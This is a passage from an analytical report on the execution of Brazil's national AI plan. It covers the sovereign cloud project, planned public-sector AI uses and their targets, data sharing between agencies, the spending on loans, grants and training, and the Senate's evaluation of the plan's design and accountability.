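- The parties settle the model and its legal and financial analysis by 20 April 2027.
- They draft the documents for choosing a partner by 20 July 2027.
- They carry out the chosen model by 20 January 2028.

In November ABDI said it would open the call for partners in January 2027, about six months before the drafting deadline. Either the work is well ahead of schedule or the January call will be an earlier, less binding step. Even if the work is ahead of schedule, Serpro would probably have little time to get a new platform working before the plan ends in 2028.

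### Data in Brazil and data beyond foreign reach

Data stored in Brazil can still be subject to foreign law. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American provider controls, even if the server is in Brasília. Chinese companies have a legal duty to assist state intelligence work. The risk depends on who operates the machines and holds the encryption keys. If only Serpro can read the data, an order to the supplier may yield no readable data.

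Even if Brazil controls its data, it still depends on suppliers, as with the supercomputers, because a company can stop sending updates or renewing licences. Serpro's Government Cloud runs technology from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Huawei, Google and Oracle. The data and operations stay in Brazil, but Serpro has no say in how the platforms develop, as Queiroz (2026) explained in *Governo troca autossuficiência por controle de dependências na Nuvem Brasileira*.

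The Brazilian Cloud is meant to address this second problem, although only for software. At the first market consultation, on 3 September 2026, Serpro manager Alexandre Improta said that the platform would not be entirely Brazilian. The project does not include buying hardware, and agencies will keep renting foreign clouds where these suit them. The project therefore aims for a limited form of sovereignty, which is achievable.

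Serpro tests candidate platforms by installing them in a laboratory, cutting the international connection and checking whether logins, databases, key management, backups and administration still work. Improta said the number of technical checks had grown from about 70 to 500, partly because products did not always work as documented.

The scoring is less convincing. Serpro's index gives 30% to control of data, 40% to operations and 30% to technology. If it is a simple weighted average, a supplier could get 70 points out of 100 without any of the Brazilian control over technology that the project is supposed to add. A minimum score for technology would fix this. Officials told Magalu Cloud, a Brazilian cloud company, that they had not yet set a minimum, because too high a minimum could eliminate every bidder.

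The current dependence is broad. Capital Digital's *Soberania digital* reported in November 2026 that contracts do not always make clear who controls a technology or which companies can access strategic information. For example, the National Fund for Education Development (FNDE) bought Foundry, data-analysis software from the American company Palantir, on the AWS marketplace through a R$21.66 million contract with Serpro.

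FNDE said in July 2026 that it would start phasing out Palantir's Foundry. In October it signed a new R$65.16 million contract with Serpro for cloud services, software and marketplaces. Queiroz (2026) found in *FNDE anunciou saída da Palantir, mas fechou novo contrato* that the documents do not show whether Palantir has stopped serving the fund. Foreign software is still foreign when bought through a state company, and its supplier can be harder to identify.

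Serpro is also negotiating a data centre of about 12 megawatts in Brasília, with liquid cooling for AI chips, according to Queiroz in *Serpro prepara rede nacional de data centers*. Twelve megawatts is four times the power limit of the Macaíba supercomputer. Serpro blacked out the price in the public version of its purchasing plan.

### Planned uses in public services

The table lists some of the main uses in the 2024 proposal, with the science council's own targets.

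| Area | Planned use | Budget | Target or status in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Help diagnose strokes, pneumonia, tuberculosis and some cancers | R$60 million | 5 hospitals in year one, 20 in year two |
| Health | Support decisions on buying specialised medicines | R$2.5 million | 10 health units, then 50 |
| Health | Find irregular hospital and clinic billing | R$2.5 million | All 27 states and federal district in year two |
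| Education | Track attendance to reduce dropout | R$20 million | A working system |
| Education | Check invoices for school meals | R$7.5 million | Being introduced |
| Environment | Locate plant species in the Amazon | R$1 million | No number given |
| Environment | Forecast extreme climate events | R$15 million | Up to 12 months ahead, within one year |
| Administration | Help classify and judge tax disputes | R$0.5 million | Pilot |
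| Administration | Personalise communication for 50 digital services | R$26 million | By 2026 |

Most of these targets measure installations, so a hospital could install the diagnostic system, meet the target and still diagnose strokes no faster than before. The climate target has a different problem, because forecasters cannot predict individual storms a year ahead. The system could at best give the odds of a dry or very wet season.

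### From the data to the official's decision

The proposal describes each system only briefly, but the basic steps are clear enough for three of them.

In the tax project, a language model processes the file of a dispute between a taxpayer and the federal revenue service. It helps classify the case and searches for earlier rulings, including ones that conflict with each other. An official then decides the dispute. The project, which was in a pilot phase in July 2024, aims to shorten the time to judgment. A useful evaluation would compare that time with and without the tool and count how often the model missed or invented a ruling.

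The school meals software analyses invoices for food bought under the national programme that FNDE manages, and officials can use the analysis to decide which purchases to question. Invoices don't show whether the food reached the children, so somebody still has to visit schools. The government was introducing the system in 2024, so it was past the pilot stage, but it is unclear whether it is now in regular use.

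The health billing system would look for unusual patterns in the procedures that hospitals and clinics report. An auditor would then check the suspicious cases before the ministry withheld money. This check is essential because most alerts could be false. If 1% of a million bills were irregular, and the system caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged 5% of the correct ones, it would produce 9,000 correct alerts and 49,500 false ones, so about 85% of its alerts would be wrong. In 2024 the system had only been announced, with a two-year timetable that has now run out.

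There seem to be no published results for any of the three, although two had already started when the council wrote its proposal. That is disappointing, because the projects are cheap and their outcomes are easy to count.

### The government AI platform

Action 22 gave MGI R$25 million for a platform on which agencies could develop and run AI models at large scale by 2026. There is no clear evidence that the platform is operating. It is part of a R$59 million federal AI unit that was also meant to run 25 experiments, survey AI use every year and train 115,000 civil servants. The training budget is R$7.5 million, about R$65 per person, which can hardly pay for more than a short online course.

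Serpro has a separate commercial project with MeetKai Brasil, the local arm of an American company, for a "sovereign AI" platform. They expect revenue of R$31.4 million over five years. The Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) blocked the contract after a complaint from WideLabs, a Brazilian competitor, but unanimously lifted the block on 2 December 2026 (Queiroz, 2026, *TCU libera acordo do Serpro com a MeetKai para IA soberana*). The investigation continues, and the companies are proceeding at their own risk. WideLabs could still take over the business.

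### Data sharing between agencies

Most of the services above need records that different agencies hold. Dweck said the existing exchange system handles only narrow queries, such as checking one person's taxpayer number. The government has to combine many databases to offer services before people apply for them or to train a model on national data. Many of these databases are not ready, and MGI has to negotiate with each agency separately.

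The plan allocated R$107 million to this work and set a goal of saving R$6 billion by 2026, mainly by no longer asking citizens for documents that the state already has. That saving would come from better record-keeping and would not require AI. Dweck also wants to use combined data to fight benefit fraud, without changing who qualifies. But an error in one register could then spread to the others, and a family could lose a payment because two agencies spell its name differently. MGI could reduce that risk by telling people which record caused a problem and letting them correct it before a payment stops.

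### The algorithmic transparency centre

The National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI is supposed to study such risks. The council gave it R$40 million in FNDCT grants and 120 days to open, a deadline that fell in late November 2024. It was to publish a study of AI risks and transparency practices six months later. The proposal did not name a host. The Federal University of Minas Gerais is expected to host the centre, but neither its role nor the centre's opening is confirmed.

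As described, the centre would do research rather than inspect government systems, and the proposal does not oblige ministries to show it code, data or error rates. The government could give the centre that access for systems the plan finances, perhaps as a condition of the grants. The health billing system would be a sensible place to start, since auditors can check each alert against the original bill.

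## What has been spent and what assessments found

There seems to be no published total for government spending on the plan. Officials have given separate figures for loans, grants and training, mostly in the second half of 2025. By then lending to companies was ahead of schedule and grants were far behind, but many of the loans may have had little to do with the PBIA.

The figures are hard to compare because officials often said "supported" or "invested", and either word can mean that an agency has approved a project, signed a contract or paid out money.

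### How many actions have started

In August 2025, Valadares reported that 31% of the plan's actions had started or delivered something and that another 48% would start by December. According to MCTI's *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025), 25 of the 54 structuring actions had delivered results by November and 15 more had begun, which left 14 not started.

MCTI (2026) gave a much lower figure in its management report for 2025, where it reported deliveries for 25% of the planned actions. But 25 out of 54 actions is 46%, and the share is still 29% if we add the 31 immediate-impact projects on Valadares's slides and assume that none had delivered anything. The 25% may be a count of 25 actions mistakenly written as a percentage.

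The ministry also defines results broadly. Its two examples are the Santos Dumont upgrade and a call for proposals for research institutes. LNCC ordered the upgrade before the plan existed, and one of its analysts told the Senate that a cooperation project with the oil company Petrobras had made it possible. A call for proposals is only the start of research. The agencies supply the information about their own actions, so the count is largely self-assessment.

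### Loans to companies

Luis Fernandes, then acting science minister, gave the largest figures to the Senate's science committee on 22 October 2025. He said Finep had supported 596 AI projects with R$4.5 billion by July 2025, and BNDES 12 larger projects with R$1.2 billion (transcript, Senado Federal, *27ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática*, 2025).

Fernandes counted both under Action 48, the plan's lending for industrial policy. Together they total R$5.7 billion, or 63% of the R$9.1 billion planned, after 22 of the plan's 60 months. The 608 projects had already passed the target of at least 500 by 2028.

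There are good reasons to doubt that the plan caused the lending. Marconi Viana of BNDES told the same hearing that the bank's figures start in January 2023, 19 months before the plan's launch. They cover any project that includes AI in some way in the production process or the final product. If a factory borrows for a new production line with one AI inspection camera, the whole loan might count. It is unclear when Finep's count starts.

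Viana put the BNDES total at R$1.465 billion in 14 operations, with R$713 million for AI applications, R$552 million for hardware and R$200 million for data centres. Fernandes's figure is close to this total without the data centres, so he probably left them out. Another R$1.7 billion was awaiting approval.

It is also unclear how much money companies had received. In August, Valadares had said that Finep and FNDCT credit alone had paid out R$5.7 billion to 787 projects. Fernandes reached the same total only by including BNDES credit, and his account is more credible because he broke the total down by lender. The 787 projects may include grants, since the number equals Finep's 596 loans plus two sets of grant projects (166 and 25) that Valadares listed separately. The R$5.7 billion is best treated as the total approved or contracted, not the amount paid out.

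Lending for data centres was much slower. BNDES opened a R$2 billion credit line in 2024, but by October 2025 it had financed about R$200 million, less than a tenth of the R$2.3 billion in the plan.

### Grants

The table shows the main grants for which officials gave an amount. CNPq is the federal agency that funds researchers, and Embrapii shares the cost of industrial research with companies.

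| Grant | Amount | Stage by August–October 2025 | Where it came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 808 CNPq research projects | R$125 million | Awarded | Regular calls, not specific to AI |
| Nine national AI institutes | R$98 million | Selected | Existing programme |
| Four AI research centres | R$52 million | Awarded by Finep | Existing infrastructure programme |
| Embrapii projects with companies | R$102 million | Allocated from FNDCT; payments unclear | Existing programme |
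| 25 AI projects for public bodies | R$74.7 million | R$40.5 million paid | Finep calls linked to EBIA |
| Linking government databases | R$100 million | Allocated from FNDCT; payments unclear | 2025 funding for the plan |

These grants total about R$552 million, or 6.5% of the R$8.47 billion in grants and budget money that the plan expects. The true share is probably higher, because the list leaves out scholarships and most of the ministries' own spending. But it would have to be more than five times the 6.5% figure to match the share of the plan's period that has passed.

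Part of the gap is due to the delayed supercomputer, which has R$1.8 billion of the grant money. Fernandes said the PBIA would not exist if Congress had not banned the government from freezing FNDCT money. The ban protects the grants from budget cuts but does not prevent delays in tendering.

Little of this money is clearly new. CNPq's R$125 million, for example, went to AI researchers who won ordinary grants and fellowships in competition with researchers in other fields. Their proposals made up 12% of the total in one call and 5% in the other. Many would presumably have won the money without an AI plan.

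The 25 projects for public bodies have the best records. Finep pays companies to develop a tool for a problem that an agency has set, and the agency decides whether the prototype works. In the first two rounds, agencies approved 16 of 17 prototypes, but the judges were the future users rather than independent testers. One project, with R$3.5 million from Finep, is meant to rank chest X-rays by urgency at a public hospital in Porto Alegre. Finep had paid 86% of the first round's money but only 11% of the third's, as expected for newer contracts.

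Valadares presented these projects as results of the PBIA. Caetano Penna, a director of the Center for Management and Strategic Studies (CGEE), the think tank that helped draft the plan, told the Senate that such calls were among EBIA's achievements. Both can be partly right because the later rounds overlap with the plan, but the same projects should not count as results of both.

### Research centres

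The national institutes are one of the few areas where the government clearly beat its target. Each is a network of research groups with several years of funding. The plan's target was four institutes in AI. Valadares counted seven in August 2025, and Fernandes said in October that CNPq had selected nine, up from three. Four of the seven were in Pernambuco and Pará, outside the richer South and Southeast, where most AI research is done. The R$98 million comes to about R$11 million per institute, which is useful for research but would not buy much computing.

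Demand for Finep's AI centre funding is much greater than supply. A new call attracted requests for R$447 million, more than eight times what the first four centres received.

Brazil also has a separate network of applied AI research centres, which originated in EBIA and has been built up since 2020 by MCTI, the São Paulo research foundation FAPESP and the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee. Penna counted 11 centres, with two more on the way, working on health, farming, industry, cybersecurity and other fields.

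Research capacity is not Brazil's main weakness, however. Penna said that Brazil ranked 15th in the world for scientific papers on AI, but none of the 25 largest holders of AI patents in CGEE's study was Brazilian-owned. Among Brazilian holders, public universities had the most patents. More institutes will not close this gap between papers and patents unless companies use the research, so it matters whether the Action 48 loans pay for new technology or for ordinary equipment.

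### Training and scholarships

| Activity | Reported figure | Plan's target, if given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Degree places in AI and related subjects | 8,104 authorised in 2024 | 5,000 |
| Courses for small businesses and public managers | Over 130,000 enrolments | None given |
| Course for schoolteachers | Opened for 40,000 | None given |
| Training for civil servants | 12,000 trained | 115,000 by 2026 |
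| National AI Olympiad for students | 716,000 entrants in the first edition | None given |

The degree figure may overstate the plan's success because it counts authorised places rather than enrolled students, and includes places at private universities. It also covers all of 2024, although the government launched the plan only at the end of July. Sebrae, the small-business support service, provided the business courses, one of them with Google and the Brazilian online school Alura. Sebrae did not report how many people completed the courses, and enrolments in free online courses usually far exceed completions.

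Civil service training had reached about a tenth of its target. Valadares's slide dates this to May 2024, two months before the launch, but the correct date is probably May 2025, because the same column lists the 2024 survey of AI use as finished.

Spending on scholarships is harder to track. In August 2025 Valadares still listed CNPq's AI scholarships, in Brazil and abroad, as due to start later that year. In October Fernandes said that Capes, the agency for postgraduate education, had launched AI scholarships and was paying for doctorates abroad. He did not tell the senators how many students were being funded or how much it cost.

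### The missing annual report

The group that manages the plan must report on its execution every year. According to MCTI, on 25 November 2025 the group's members saw a new monitoring dashboard and agreed to present a first-year report and quarterly bulletins in January 2026. As of early December 2026, the report does not seem to have been published.

The group may still have written it, since it has no duty to publish. But the government has asked the public to support a R$23 billion plan, so it should let people read the results. The dashboard helps, but it doesn't replace a report that explains delays and compares spending with the budget. The latest official count for the whole plan appears to be the doubtful 25% for 2025.

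At the November meeting the group also decided to meet every 60 days instead of every month. It had grown to 18 bodies, including the Health Ministry, which was not on Valadares's list in August. Universities, companies and civil society still had no seats of their own.

### The Senate's evaluation

The Senate science committee's December 2025 evaluation covers EBIA and the PBIA as a single national AI policy. The rapporteur, Senator Marcos Pontes, examined the official documents and that year's public hearings against nine criteria from a Senate guide. He judged eight partly met and one insufficiently met.

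| Criterion | Rating | Main problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans and objectives | Partly met | Few quantified targets, no baseline, no record of alternatives considered |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Partly met | No formal indicators or timetable for measuring them |
| Legal and institutional basis | Partly met | No AI law, no formal division of responsibilities |
| Participation | Partly met | No clear link between public input and decisions |
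| Capacity and resources | Partly met | Too few AI specialists in government |
| Budget | Partly met | No public table linking budget lines to results |
| Coordination | Partly met | Coordinating bodies lack clear powers |
| Risk management and internal control | Insufficiently met | No systematic method, stress tests or contingency plans |
| Accountability | Partly met | No regular progress reports, unclear final responsibility |

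The lack of a baseline is probably the hardest problem to fix later. Unless someone records how long a hospital takes to read an urgent X-ray today, nobody can show next year that AI sped up the process. Pontes wants controlled experiments or comparison groups, with results broken down by race, gender, region and income. Without them, he warns, the government could expand systems based on "illusory evidence".

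His complaint about the budget is easy to confirm. He found no public table of the policy's budget codes for each year, with the amounts authorised and spent. With such a table, senators could have checked whether the R$5.7 billion came from Finep alone or from Finep and BNDES together.

Pontes also could not identify who is ultimately responsible for results. The coordinating bodies have no clear power to veto a project, settle a dispute or withhold money from an agency that ignores common standards. If a medical AI system failed, it would be unclear who had to stop it. This also makes the low rating for risk management seem fair. Pontes found that the documents acknowledge ethical and operational risks, but he found no public record of incidents or how they were corrected.

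He proposed six recommendations for the president, who does not have to follow them:

- Create a public dashboard of AI indicators, broken down by region, theme and population group.
- Give the AI research centres multi-year funding tied to scientific, social and economic targets.
- Train people through federal institutes and state universities, with priority for the North, Northeast and Centre-West.
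- Set up a permanent interministerial body to coordinate the policy.
- Write further rules on algorithm audits and impact assessments.
- Connect AI policy with industrial policy and reward companies whose products meet ethical standards and work with other systems.

The audit rules would probably add the most, because they address the worst-rated criterion. The interministerial working group and the industrial policy loans already cover part of what the fourth and sixth recommendations propose. The working group needs more authority, and creating another body would not necessarily provide it.

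### How much weight the evaluation can bear

The finding on targets is only partly right, because the 2024 proposal set them for most actions. Penna told the October hearing that every action had a target and a deadline, and that CGEE kept the indicators even though they were not in the plan's final text. CGEE also described an internal form for tracking progress. This is the government's best answer to Pontes, but the public still cannot hold ministries to indicators it cannot see. Penna promised a public dashboard by the end of 2025, and MCTI announced one in December, which Pontes did not mention.

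The ratings are also hard to interpret because they cover both documents together, and EBIA and the PBIA may deserve different marks on the same criterion. The evaluation is mostly about design. Pontes chaired the October hearing, but his text uses none of the lending, grant or training figures that officials gave there. The quality of a plan's indicators does not determine whether it produces results such as good research centres.

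Pontes also had reasons to criticise the current plan and to be kind to the earlier strategy, because he was Jair Bolsonaro's science minister when the ministry adopted EBIA and now sits in the Senate for Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, in opposition to Lula. The evaluation calls the applied research centres one of the most tangible results of EBIA. But he criticised both documents for missing targets and indicators, and he congratulated Fernandes on the plan's results at the hearing. His main findings are that documents are missing, which the government could easily disprove by publishing them.

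Members of the public sent more than 250 questions and comments to the October hearing. One woman from São Paulo asked whether the plan promoted innovation or merely legitimised a technology without effective social control. Others asked about deepfakes, copyright and jobs. Penna replied that most of the questions concerned regulation, and that the plan's drafters had tried to support Congress on this rather than get in its way. He added that the algorithmic transparency centre would deal with many of these questions, but the centre was still in preparation in October 2025.
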